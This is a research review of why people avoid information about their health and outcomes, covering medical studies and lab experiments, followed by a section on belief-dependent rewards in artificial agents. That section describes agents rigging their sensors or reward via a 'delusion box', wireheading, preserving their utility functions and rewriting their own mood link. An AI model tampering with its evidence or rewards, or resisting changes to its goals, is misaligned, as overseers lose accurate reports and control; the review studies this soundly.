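People seem to avoid information more often when it concerns diseases that doctors can't treat. Both Good's theorem and the theory of painful beliefs could explain this, because information about an incurable disease is less useful and more frightening. The pattern is uncertain, since the intervals overlap and the figure for Alzheimer's disease comes from only three studies.

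The 40 per cent for Huntington's disease can probably be reconciled with a study in which about 93 per cent of people went without the test for ten years. Offer and colleagues count people who say they are likely to avoid information along with people who actually do, and Oster and colleagues note that people are usually much keener on a hypothetical test than on a real one. The overall figure of 30 per cent also includes people who never returned for a result, and in Malawi ten cents was enough to bring many such people in. It is therefore not an estimate of how many people avoid information because it would hurt.

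The strongest predictors of avoidance were fear of stigma (a correlation of 0.36), low confidence in managing one's own health (0.28), feeling overwhelmed by information (0.26) and distrust of the medical system (0.25). Anxiety had a correlation of only 0.14, so it accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in avoidance between people, and how threatening people found the disease had a correlation of zero. These weak correlations don't rule out painful beliefs as a reason for avoidance, because someone who feels more threatened has more to fear from a result but also more to gain from acting on it, and the two effects could cancel out.

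The Max Planck Institute for Human Development argues in *One in three people avoid information about their own health* that high costs can't explain avoidance in countries such as Germany, where insurers often pay for check-ups. This is plausible, but the review couldn't compare countries, and people with health insurance were slightly less likely to avoid information. Offer and colleagues also planned to analyse how avoidance affects health and well-being but found too few data, so we don't know whether avoiding medical information makes people happier.

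### Designs that isolate painful beliefs

Golman and colleagues call avoidance active only if a person knows the information exists and would still avoid it if it were free. Few of the studies above meet this standard, but researchers could rule out the other explanations one at a time:

| Other explanation | How to rule it out |
|---|---|
| Cost or effort | Take the sample from everyone and make ignorance the expensive option |
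| Insurance or stigma | Give results anonymously and in private |
| No use for the result | Choose a condition for which informed people behave differently |
| Inattention or procrastination | Ask for a yes or no on the spot |
| Self-control | Let people commit to a plan before they hear the result |

Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ganguly and Tasoff that meets the first condition. Participants could learn whether they had either of two types of herpes, both incurable, but had to give up $10 if they didn't want to know. Five per cent gave up the money to avoid the result for the first type, and 16 per cent did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. Neither cost nor inattention can explain why people would pay not to know. Stigma is harder to exclude, because the second type is sexually transmitted.

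Surveys can also separate the motives, though less reliably. Sullivan, Lansky and Drake (2004), also cited in Golman and colleagues' review, surveyed more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 per cent never went back for the result, and 23 per cent of these said they had been afraid to. Only about 4 per cent of those tested therefore reported staying away out of fear, although others may not have wanted to admit to it.

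A small change to the Malawi experiment would have measured fear more directly. Thornton's participants got their money only after hearing a result. If she had paid some of them just for walking the two kilometres to the tent, the share who then left without asking for their result would have shown how many people didn't want to know.

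## Laboratory tests of anticipatory motives, 1972 to 2026

In a laboratory, an experimenter can give everyone the same odds, control when they learn the outcome, and make sure they can't do anything about it. Someone who cared only about outcomes would then pay nothing to hear the result early or late. Paying for either is evidence that she cares about what she believes while she waits.

In an early experiment in 1972, the psychologists James Averill and Miriam Rosenn let people who were waiting for an electric shock listen either for a warning signal or to music. Some people could escape the shock if they heard the warning, but not all of them listened for it. Others couldn't escape, so the warning was no use to them, but some still listened for it. We can't tell how strongly people wanted to hear or avoid the warning, because the music may have been pleasant in itself and nobody had to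 pay for their choice.

### Paying to know and paying not to know

Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, tested whether people would pay to get information sooner or to delay it. Each of their 194 subjects had two sealed envelopes, one with a 10 per cent chance of containing $10 and the other with a 10 per cent chance of containing $100. Subjects could open both at the end of the session, 20 to 40 minutes later, and keep any money they found. They could also give up 50 cents to open an envelope immediately or to leave it closed until the end.

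| | Paid to open it early | Paid to wait |
|---|---|---|
| $10 envelope | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| $100 envelope | 42.8% | 24.7% |

People were much keener to know about the larger prize, and fewer paid to delay finding out about the $100 than about the $10. If those who waited were protecting their hopes, more should have paid when the prize was $100, since they had more to hope for. Over a third of the subjects gave up 50 cents, half the average value of the $10 envelope, to keep it closed for half an hour, which is also odd. Some may have misunderstood the question.

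Ganguly and Tasoff repeated the lottery with 99 people, using visible banknotes and real dice in case subjects had doubted that the $100 existed. Only 34 per cent paid for any change in timing, compared with 83 per cent in the original experiment. Only 13 per cent would pay for useless early information about either prize, and 17 per cent would pay to delay hearing about the $100. When they had to choose which prize to hear about first, 18 per cent gave up money to hear about the $100 and 10 per cent to hear about the $10, so prize size still had an effect in that comparison. Ganguly and Tasoff suspect that people spent less because the experimenter was close by and they wanted to look sensible. If so, the original figures may be closer to what people want in private, but the preference can't be very strong.

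The original subjects could give up $10 to avoid a test for either type of herpes, and 93 per cent of them considered type 2 worse. According to Claremont Graduate University's *CGU study finds that college students will pay to avoid STD testing* (2014), the researchers drew blood even from people who then refused the tests, so no one could avoid the needle by refusing.

In the full sample, 6.7 per cent gave up the money to avoid the type 1 test and 11.9 per cent to avoid the type 2 test, but the abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* reports that subjects were three times as likely to avoid the type 2 test. That ratio comes from the 96 people who made the herpes choices before the lottery choices, of whom five avoided the type 1 test and 15 the type 2 test. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein quote the percentages for this group, 5 and 16, in their review. The full-sample figures imply that eight of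 the other 98 people avoided each test. There is good reason to prefer the first group, because the lottery couldn't have affected its answers, but the evidence that people avoid news more when they fear it more then depends on a difference of ten people.

The refusals themselves are harder to dismiss, because a positive result is useful, for instance for protecting a partner, and these subjects paid not to have it. Of the 25 people who avoided at least one test, ten said that in general they would rather not know whether they had herpes. Nine of those ten said a positive result would cause them unnecessary stress or anxiety, and five worried about other people finding out. Yet more people paid $10 to take a test than paid $10 to avoid it, with 23 per cent paying to take the test for type 1 and 25 per cent for type 2.

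In a third experiment, Ganguly and Tasoff asked 236 people when they would get tested for two fictional diseases. Participants rated one disease as much more frightening than the other, but about the same share would avoid each test (15 per cent for the worse disease and 16 per cent for the milder one).

### Waiting for a shock

In *Beliefs and Utility*, the German economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann (2016) describe experiments in which subjects waited under the threat of 30 painful electric shocks over four minutes. People in a separate group wanted an average of 8.30 euros to go through the shocks.

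Each subject picked five envelopes out of ten, half of which contained a red card. Three or more red cards meant shocks, so the risk was exactly 50 per cent. The shocks would begin 15 minutes later. The subject could see the cards immediately or after 12 minutes, and could not change the result either way.

Of 92 people who faced this choice or a version with different odds, 76 per cent wanted to know immediately. Some had a risk of only 1 in 252 and others 251 in 252, but at least 73 per cent of every group chose early news. The experiment showed no sign of the pattern behind Eliaz and Spiegler's objection, in which only optimists want to know, though with about 30 people in each group it could have missed a moderate difference.

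Falk and Zimmermann then tested whether people would rather find out later if they had something else to think about. Two groups of 30 played a general-knowledge quiz for four minutes before choosing when to see their cards. The first group knew they would return to the quiz during the 12-minute wait, at a separate computer, out of sight of the shock machine. The second knew they would spend the wait sitting in front of the machine. In the first group, 48 per cent wanted to know immediately, compared with 80 per cent in the second.

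Perhaps the first group just didn't want news to spoil their concentration. To check, Falk and Zimmermann replaced the shocks with an even chance of winning two euros. Of the people with the quiz, 69 per cent wanted to know immediately, compared with 62 per cent of those without it. The quiz made people less keen on early news only when they had something to dread. This may help explain why so many people at risk of Huntington's disease don't take the test. They have years of ordinary life to distract them, whereas most of Falk and Zimmermann's subjects had a shock machine in front of them. *Attention and Dread* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2024), the published version of the study, again reports that most people want early news and that they find later news more attractive when they can focus on something else.

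### The same odds, described differently

The Kreps–Porteus theory treats a draw that has already happened, but that the agent hears about later, the same as a draw that hasn't happened yet. Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, found that people treat them differently. Her subjects wanted to know sooner when she presented the choice as one between sources of information, and later when she presented it as a lottery with several stages. They paid to get information in the first case and to avoid it in the second.

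Besides the difference in wording, the outcome was already settled in the first case and still open in the second, according to an earlier abstract of the study in Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar*. People may feel that they can keep hoping until the draw takes place, but become curious once there is an answer. This can't fully explain why people avoid information, because a person at risk of Huntington's disease already has the mutation or doesn't, and by this reasoning she should be eager to know.

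Experimental results are mixed on whether people dislike getting news in pieces, as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory of news utility predicts. Falk and Zimmermann let 93 people choose between seeing five cards that revealed the news all at once and seeing one every three minutes. About 90 per cent chose to see them all at once. Because seeing the cards one by one also delayed the full answer, Falk and Zimmermann compared this figure with the 76 per cent who chose early news over late news. The difference of 14 points suggests that people dislike getting news in pieces as well as waiting for it. But Nielsen found no such dislike, and nor did Zimmermann in an earlier experiment with news about money. In *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, most subjects chose to learn an uncertain value gradually but an uncertain probability all at once. Standard theories treat the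 two cases alike, so a choice of gradual news may partly reflect which kind of information people find easier or more enjoyable to process.

### Clues that leave room for hope

Schweizer and Szech had proposed medical tests in which only good news is conclusive. Masatlioglu, Orhun and Raymond (2023), in *Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness*, tested whether people want information like this when it has no practical use. In their first experiment, 700 people in Michigan each had an even chance of winning $10, depending on a die that the experimenter had already rolled and covered with a cup. They would see the die about half an hour later. Until then, a computer could give them a clue based on the result, and they chose between two types of clue, or between a clue and no information.

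With one type of clue, half of the winners got a good clue and no losers did. A subject therefore had a one-in-four chance of learning that she had won, and otherwise her chance of having won fell to one third. These are the same probabilities as in the mixed blood sample from two people at risk of Huntington's disease. Masatlioglu and colleagues call such a clue positively skewed. With a negatively skewed clue, the subject had a one-in-four chance of learning that she had lost, and otherwise her chance of having won rose to two thirds.

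When they had to choose between these two, 79 per cent preferred the positively skewed clue. Other groups compared a single source with learning nothing until the end:

| Source offered | Share who wanted it | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| The full answer | 70% | 8 cents |
| Negatively skewed clue | 72% | 11 cents |
| Positively skewed clue | 87% | 24 cents |

Offering a less informative, positively skewed clue instead of the full answer cut refusals from 30 to 13 per cent. In a second experiment, Masatlioglu and colleagues gave 54 people who had refused the full answer a choice between a positively skewed clue and a less informative balanced one. Thirty chose the skewed clue, so many of them weren't trying to learn as little as possible.

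The effect was smaller when the subject was Alzheimer's disease. In a survey of 626 adults aged 40 or over, 28 per cent said they would refuse a hypothetical genetic test for both protective and risky variants of a gene, and 24 per cent said they would refuse one for the protective variant alone. In a study of feedback on an IQ test, participants actually received the information they chose. Adding a positively skewed option would have raised the share who learned something about their rank from 82 to 86.5 per cent.

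Gauriot, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Reproduction of "Intrinsic Information Preferences and Skewness"*, reran the analysis on the original data and confirmed the results. The main contrary evidence is the experiment by Gul, Natenzon and colleagues, whose subjects preferred negatively skewed news, in which bad news is decisive and good news is inconclusive. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that the chance of winning in that experiment changed along with the type of news, so it is unclear which change the subjects were responding to. When the chance of winning was one third, the average subject preferred negatively skewed news to the full answer, but when it was two thirds, most preferred the full answer.

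### Seeing what one hopes to see

Participants in all these experiments were told the odds, which left little room for self-deception. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, gave people ambiguous evidence instead. In their first experiment, participants saw a pattern on a screen and had to say which of two types it was. One type meant a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. The answer had no effect on the shock, and a correct answer could earn a bonus, so participants did best by answering as accurately as they could.

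Someone who wants to believe she is safe will misidentify a pattern more often when it signals danger. Participants showed this bias in each of Engelmann and colleagues' first four experiments, which had a total of 1,114 participants. The threat was a shock in one experiment and a loss of money in the other three. The bias was larger when the patterns were harder to tell apart, and people who reported more anxiety were more biased. A fifth experiment, with 600 people, described the same sums as either losses or gains. People showed the bias for losses but were slightly pessimistic for gains.

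This is better evidence of motivated optimism than the study of Huntington's patients, because the experimenters chose at random which pattern was dangerous and the participants had no disease that might affect their judgement. It may also explain why earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking, which nearly all used gains, had mixed results. A survey described in PsyPost's *The psychology behind why we pay to avoid uncertainty* found a similar imbalance. Losses affected people about twice as much as gains once they had happened, but the imbalance was three times as great while people were still waiting for them.

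### Anticipation or curiosity?

A person who opens an envelope early may want to enjoy good news for longer or may just be curious. One way to separate these motives is to change how good the possible news is without changing how uncertain it is. Zhu, Xiang and Ludvig (2017), in *Information Seeking as Chasing Anticipated Prediction Errors*, did this with pictures. On each trial, participants had an even chance of seeing either of two kinds of picture 20 seconds later, and could choose to find out immediately which kind it would be. The analysis included choices from 69 participants.

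| Possible pictures | Chose to find out immediately |
|---|---|
| Gruesome or neutral | 43% |
| Gruesome or erotic | 60% |
| Erotic or neutral | 72% |

The uncertainty was the same in all three cases, so a simple wish to reduce it can't explain the differences. But the 43 per cent was not statistically distinguishable from 50 per cent, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people seek out good news than that they avoid bad news.

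Psychologists have built learning models to explain such choices. In the model of Kiyohito Iigaya and colleagues (2016), as Zhu and colleagues describe it, people and animals savour rewards they know are coming, much as in Loewenstein's theory. Savouring alone didn't explain why people and animals want advance notice more when the wait is longer, so Iigaya and colleagues added a mechanism that boosts anticipation. Zhu and colleagues propose instead that people imagine the possible news, pay more attention to the good possibilities, and enjoy the imagined surprise. They found that their model fitted the choices better than one with a fixed bonus for information, but they didn't fit the savouring model to the same data, so their experiment doesn't show whether surprise or savouring explains the choices better.

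An experiment from Columbia University, published in 2019, found both curiosity and savouring, often in the same person. Each of 257 participants would receive the sum of two random prizes and could learn the size of one in advance. Someone who wanted only to reduce uncertainty about the total would always check the prize with the wider range. About half of the participants tended to choose prizes with a wider range and also prizes with a higher average. Another 17 per cent responded only to the range and 18 per cent only to the average. When the prizes were losses, people tended to check the one with the smaller expected loss, though this wasn't detectable among those who did the loss version first. The Kreps–Porteus formula can't explain why people care about the average, because it depends only on the total payoff.

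People may also want information that can't change their decision because it would make them feel surer of it. Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter studied this motive in *Paying For Confidence* (2010). Masatlioglu and colleagues report that people in that experiment were much less interested in early information after they had made their decision.

Brain research doesn't yet separate these motives. Falk and Zimmermann cite brain-imaging work by Gregory Berns and colleagues (2006) as evidence that the prospect of a shock is unpleasant in itself. Other researchers have found that the brain's reward systems respond to advance information even if it is useless, but either curiosity or savouring could produce that response.

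### Are people generally averse to information?

In most of these experiments, most people wanted useless information early. The share was 76 per cent for shocks and 70 and 78 per cent in the two Michigan laboratory experiments. The main exceptions were the $10 envelope, Ganguly and Tasoff's repeat of the lottery, and Nielsen's multi-stage lotteries. People are therefore not information-averse in general. By the curvature rule, a person who wants useless information has a convex utility function over beliefs, at least in that situation. Only about a quarter of people seem to have a concave one.

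But we can't assume the same majority would want a genetic test. Laboratory subjects choose between knowing now and knowing a few minutes later, whereas a patient who refuses a test may not know for decades. Suppose satisfying her curiosity gives a person 5 units of utility, once, and hope gives her 1 unit for every day she doesn't know. She would want to know now if she would find out in 12 minutes anyway, but would refuse if she could go ten years without finding out. An experiment with a short wait therefore captures the full effect of curiosity but very little of the effect of hope.

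### How well each model predicts the results

| Finding | Concave utility over beliefs | News utility | Attention | Chosen optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people want useless news early | Wrong | Right | Right, if they can't be distracted | Wrong |
| A distraction makes later news more attractive | No prediction | No prediction | Right | No prediction |
| People prefer news all at once (disputed) | Wrong | Right | No special dislike of pieces | Wrong |
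| People prefer positively skewed clues | Depends on the shape | Wrong | No clear prediction | Partly right |
| People misread signs of a coming loss | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | Right |

A utility function that is concave at every belief can describe only people who refuse all the information they are offered. To describe someone who refuses the full answer but accepts a positively skewed clue, the function must be concave at low probabilities of winning and convex at high ones, like the one for the patient in Schweizer and Szech's model. Unlike that patient, subjects waiting to hear whether they had won $10 had nothing to plan, so their anticipatory feelings alone would have to produce that shape.

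Kőszegi and Rabin's version of news utility correctly predicts that people want early news, but it can't explain their taste for positively skewed clues. Suppose someone has an even chance of a prize worth 100, a fall in her prospects counts twice as much as an equal rise, and early news counts as much as late news. A positively skewed clue then gives her an expected news utility of −12.5 when she gets it and −16.7 when she learns the result. A negatively skewed clue gives her the same two values. Duraj and He's version, which values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus twice its square root, wrongly predicts that people prefer negatively skewed clues. In the same example, expected news utility is −8.1 with a positively skewed clue, −3.5 if she hears everything at once, and −1.7 with a negatively skewed clue. Gul and colleagues' subjects fit this ranking better than the Michigan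 subjects do.

Golman and Loewenstein's theory of attention is the only one of the four that predicted the effect of the quiz. It also fits Golman and colleagues' finding, from feedback on a test, that people seek news more when it might be good. But in this theory, curiosity makes people want bad news early and attention makes them want it late, so either choice can fit unless the experimenter controls one of the two. For example, someone with a 251-in-252 risk of shocks should be reluctant to have the news confirmed, yet most people facing that risk wanted to know immediately. Falk and Zimmermann reconcile this with the theory by arguing that people sitting in front of a shock machine can't stop thinking about it anyway.

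The theory that people choose how optimistic to be is poor at predicting when they want information. Falk and Zimmermann take it to predict that people will delay getting the answer so they can keep believing what they like. This prediction requires people to decide about the information before they settle on a belief, as in Oster and colleagues' model. Engelmann and colleagues' results support the theory's central claim, that people shade their beliefs to feel better, but not its claim that they weigh what they lose by doing so. Raising the bonus for accuracy by up to 200 times didn't reduce the bias in their first three experiments. In the fourth, where people could look at the pattern for longer, a higher bonus did reduce the bias, but only among those who tried harder and became more accurate. Larger losses made people more anxious but not detectably more biased.

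Chosen optimism better explains which clues people accept. Suppose a person can convince herself that she has won $10 unless she has proof that she lost, and that this belief is worth 1 to her. With no information, she gets 1. With a positively skewed clue, she still gets 1, because it never proves that she lost. A negatively skewed clue gives her ¾ on average, and the full answer gives her ½. She would refuse the full answer but have no objection to a positively skewed clue. However, she wouldn't pay for that clue, though many of the Michigan subjects would have. She would also have no preference between two skewed clues if neither was conclusive, while most subjects still preferred the positively skewed one. The theory best fits people who refuse the full answer. In the Alzheimer's survey, 19 per cent of them would take a test for the protective variant, but only 4 per cent would take one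 for the risky variant.

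## Whether an artificial agent would have utility from beliefs, 2010 to 2026

Engineers can give an artificial agent utility from beliefs by writing it into the agent's reward. Some have done this to make agents look for information, and a different reward formula would make an agent avoid it.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Robots and planning programs often have to act without knowing the state of the world. Engineers usually model such tasks as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. In the Tiger problem, a standard test case, an agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger, and it can listen before opening one. In any POMDP, each action a may change the hidden state s, produces an observation, and earns a reward r(s, a). The agent assigns a probability to every state. These probabilities form its belief state b, which it updates by Bayes' rule. It looks for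 the plan with the highest expected total reward, where each step of delay usually reduces a reward to a fraction γ of its value.

The expected reward of an action is Σ b(s)r(s, a), which is linear in the belief b. The value of the best plan is therefore convex in b, as in Good's proof, and the agent has no reason to refuse free information.

In *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues pointed out that some tasks don't fit a reward r(s, a) that depends only on the current state and action. For example, a robot that has to find out where an object is hidden can succeed without ever seeing it, by searching every place but one. The reward can't reflect this success, because only the robot's knowledge has changed. They therefore replaced r(s, a) with ρ(b, a), which can be any function of the belief state, and called the result a ρPOMDP.

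Araya-López and colleagues argue that designers sometimes separate finding things out from using them, as when a surveillance system's designer doesn't know what it will find or how anyone will respond. This is their answer to an objection they raise themselves, that information is always a means to something else, so a well-designed task should reward whatever the information is for.

A common choice for ρ is negative entropy, which is highest when the agent is certain and lowest when it considers every state equally likely. This function is convex, and Araya-López and colleagues prove that if ρ is convex, so is the value of the best plan, however many steps remain. An agent with such a reward wants information even when it has no other use for it. Araya-López and colleagues consider only convex rewards, partly because these suit a task of gathering information and partly because existing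 algorithms for POMDPs rely on convexity.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, reward an agent for information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of its beliefs. On an eight-by-eight grid, their agent succeeded in 66.5 per cent of trials, while an agent that planned equally far ahead using only the ordinary rewards succeeded in 2.5 per cent. By Good's theorem, the second agent would also value the information if it planned far enough ahead to see its use, so the reward for information gain mainly makes up for short-sighted planning. In one simple environment, however, this reward led the agent to gather more information than it could put to good use.

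Cooper and Velasquez derive their reward from active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as forms of statistical inference, and argue that this fixes the weight on information at exactly 1. But they take the task's other rewards as given, so the designer still decides how curious the agent is by choosing the scale of those rewards. Multiplying them all by ten would make information matter a tenth as much to Cooper and Velasquez's agent, though it wouldn't change an ordinary agent's choices.

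Engineers can also reward uncertainty. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) includes a concave reward that rises as the agent's belief gets closer to treating every state as equally likely. A designer might want this to protect privacy. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) mentions tasks that aim to minimise information, or to gather some while protecting someone's privacy. In *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025), the reward may depend on the belief both before and after each step, so it could represent news utility, in which falls in the agent's prospects count more than equal rises.

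### An agent that declines a free sensor

Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states is true. Before it guesses, it also earns a belief reward of 4b(1 − b), where b is the probability it assigns to the first state. This reward is 1 when the agent thinks the states are equally likely and 0 when it is certain. The agent can use a perfect sensor at no charge.

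| | Expected reward for the guess | Belief reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't use the sensor | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Uses the sensor | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

The agent does not use the sensor, even though it will then guess wrong half the time. It would make the same choice with any other starting belief short of certainty. If it is 80 per cent sure of one state, it gets 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 without the sensor and 1 with it.

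A weaker belief reward makes the agent more selective about using the sensor. With a belief reward of 1.6b(1 − b), the agent uses the sensor at even odds, because doing so adds 0.5 to its expected reward from guessing and removes only 0.4 of belief reward. If it is already 80 per cent sure, it declines, because the sensor would add only 0.2 and remove 0.256.

The length of the task also affects whether the agent uses the sensor. Suppose the belief reward is only 0.4b(1 − b), but the agent receives it at each of ten steps before guessing. In a one-step trial, it would use the sensor, since 1 is more than 0.5 + 0.1. Over ten steps, staying uncertain would earn it 0.5 + 1, so it would refuse a sensor that it could use only at the start. If it could use the sensor at any time, it would wait until just before the guess and earn 2. A designer who tested the agent only on short tasks would not see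 this delay.

The agent's present and future selves don't conflict here, because its belief state is about the world outside it, so its current reward can't depend on what it will choose later. The anxious woman in the discussion of Caplin and Leahy's model wanted to restrict her own later choices because she foresaw that she would gamble. An artificial agent would have her problem only if its reward depended on beliefs about its own future acts.

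### Belief rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

Some belief rewards do not change what an agent does. In 1999, the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied how designers could give a learning agent extra rewards as hints without changing which behaviour is best. Careless hints can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles may learn to drive in circles.

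Their solution, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state. An agent that moves from one state to the next receives an extra γΦ(next) − Φ(current). A POMDP becomes an ordinary decision process if we treat the agent's belief as the state, so the method also works for beliefs. Over T steps, the extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(b_T) − Φ(b₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero when the task ends, only −Φ(b₀) is left. That depends on the agent's starting belief and on nothing it does, so every plan gains or loses the same amount.

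Suppose we use 4b(1 − b) as a potential for the agent with the sensor, and γ is 1. If the agent uses the sensor, it loses 1 immediately, and the correct guess then brings its total to 0. If it doesn't use the sensor, it loses 1 when the task ends, so its total is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The sensor is worth 0.5 to the agent, the same as with no belief reward, so the agent uses it.

The two agents respond to uncertainty with the same formula, but only one of them refuses information. That agent is rewarded for as long as it is uncertain, while the other is rewarded for becoming uncertain and loses that reward when the uncertainty ends. We therefore can't tell how an agent will treat information just from whether its reward depends on beliefs. News utility would cancel in the same way if a fall in prospects counted no more than an equal rise.

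Cooper and Velasquez's information reward almost has this form, with negative entropy as the potential. But their agent receives nothing extra for ending the task while still uncertain, so the rewards don't cancel. When two states are equally likely, the agent receives 0.69 for using a perfect sensor, even if the answer is useless. If the designer added a reward equal to the uncertainty left at the end, the agent would receive 0.69 with or without the sensor, and would have no reason to seek useless information.

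### Refusing the truth and faking the evidence

An agent that cares about its beliefs might interfere with its evidence instead of refusing it. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of the world and alters the agent's observations in any way it chooses. They considered four idealised agents:

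- A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward signal, sets the signal permanently to its maximum.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by what it observes, makes the box produce the observations that count as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which gets utility from predicting its next observation, makes the box produce something predictable.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many theories of its world as it can, doesn't use the box all the time, because its own made-up observations teach it nothing.

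The first agent doesn't need to be sure that the box exists to use it. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will use the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is its average reward without the box and the maximum reward is 1. If r̄ is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

This agent knows that it set the signal itself and can still receive accurate information about everything else, so it isn't deceived. Ring and Orseau add that if something could alter the agent's code, the agent would behave like one whose only aim is to survive, so it could still use accurate information about threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, however, blind themselves because they replace their real observations with false ones.

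Corrupting evidence is harder for an agent whose utility depends on what it believes. Suppose a monitoring agent is 30 per cent confident that a machine is sound, and it has a sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time. If it leaves the sensor alone, its confidence will rise to 79 per cent with probability 0.34 or fall to about 5 per cent with probability 0.66, which averages 30 per cent. If it rigs the sensor to always report "sound", and remembers doing so, it learns nothing from the report and its confidence stays at 30 per cent, just as if it had switched the sensor off. To be sure of reaching 79 per cent, the agent must also forget what it did, or update as if the sensor still worked.

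Refusing information and deceiving oneself appeal to different agents. An honest Bayesian can't expect information to raise its belief on average, so it refuses free information only if its utility is concave in its beliefs. An agent that can corrupt its inputs and then trust them gains whenever its utility rises with its belief, even if the relationship is linear.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed a way to prevent self-delusion. The agent infers a model of the world from its history of actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of that model. Because the history includes the agent's own actions, an agent that switches on a delusion box will have a model in which the box is on and the pleasant observations are weak evidence about the world. Hibbard compares utility computed from a model with his own concern for his dogs, which were out of sight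 as he wrote. He cared about how they were and would have avoided any delusion that stopped him from knowing.

Hibbard's agent computes utility from its beliefs, but this doesn't make it avoid information. When the agent's model leaves the state of the world uncertain, Hibbard averages the utilities of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. That average is linear in those probabilities, so the agent expects honest news to change its utility only through the decisions the news informs. Hibbard supports the design with two simple examples but no general proof, and it works only if the designer's description of what matters corresponds to something in the model the agent learns.

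*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also separates what the agent observes from what matters. Its formal model distinguishes an inner reward from the observed reward, which the agent may have altered, for example by making its sensor always report 1. The agent uses the observed reward as evidence about what is valuable instead of trying to maximize it.

### How a designer might create the problem by accident

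Most designers have good reason to avoid concave belief rewards, because an agent that turns down free, useful information performs worse at its task. The agent with the sensor, for example, guesses wrong half the time without that information. The usual approach of rewarding states of the world avoids this problem. Designers who do reward beliefs mostly want the agent to be curious, which requires a convex reward.

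Still, a reward meant to encourage an agent to find things out can have the opposite effect. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* includes a task of locating a visitor, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the probability it assigns to any location exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent, there are two rooms, and the agent is already 95 per cent sure that the visitor is in the first. A second sensor, which is right 80 per cent of the time, would report the other room with probability 0.23. That report would lower the agent's confidence to 83 per cent and its reward to zero. A report of the first room would make the agent more certain but leave its reward at 1. Checking the sensor therefore lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.77, so the agent doesn't check.

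Something similar could happen to a chatbot, though this is a guess. If raters prefer confident answers and the chatbot reports its confidence honestly, training could favour stopping a search once its confidence is high enough for a confident answer, even though the designer never wrote beliefs into the reward.

The other possible route is imitation, since language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of people who would rather not know. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily two older models, ChatGPT-4o and a version of Qwen, copy human preferences. In one study, they told the models that two invented currencies had the same value but that people preferred one of them. The models then favoured that currency too, though less strongly when doing so cost them more.

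The models also copied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, from texts that called it a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave them one of three reviews, which put the weight of a loss at 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times that of an equal gain. The models' own loss aversion tracked the estimate in the review they had read. However, the prompt told them to answer using only the information provided, so they may have been following instructions. The results with currencies are better evidence of copying. If models copy human tastes this easily, they could learn from research on why patients refuse tests to give the same refusals.

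### Whether the agent would change itself

A person who dreads a diagnosis may wish she were less anxious. An artificial agent might be able to make itself less anxious by rewriting its own code, but the usual view is that it wouldn't want to. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that artificial agents will try to preserve their utility functions, and Hibbard argues that, under common assumptions, agents that can modify their utility functions will choose not to. The reason is that the agent judges a proposed change by its current utility function.

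No one seems to have applied this argument to utility from beliefs, so what follows is inference. If the agent with the sensor deleted its belief reward, it would use the sensor and always guess correctly. By its current standards, that is worth 1, while keeping the reward and staying uncertain is worth 1.5, so it wouldn't delete the reward. It is also dynamically consistent, so it would never look back and find a mistake that might persuade it to delete the reward.

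But in Caplin and Leahy's model, utility comes from mental states, and beliefs matter because they cause those states. Suppose 4b(1 − b) measures how good a mood the agent's uncertainty produces. The agent could then keep valuing good moods but change how its beliefs affect its mood, so that certainty puts it in the same mood as uncertainty does now. A person who takes a sedative before opening a test result does something similar.

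| Option | Value if the agent cares about belief itself | Value if it cares about the mood a belief causes |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing and don't use the sensor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Delete the belief reward and use the sensor | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewrite the link from belief to mood and use the sensor | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Let another component read the sensor and submit the guess | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An agent would make the change if it cared about the mood, but not if it cared about the uncertainty itself. Only the offer of modification distinguishes these two kinds of agent, because they behave identically when someone offers them the sensor.

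Rewriting the link resembles using a delusion box, since the agent produces a good state directly without improving the world. It is less harmful here, though, because once the agent's mood is as good as it can be whatever it believes, mood no longer affects its choices and the agent only tries to guess correctly. If moods had no upper limit, the agent might keep improving them forever and neglect the task.

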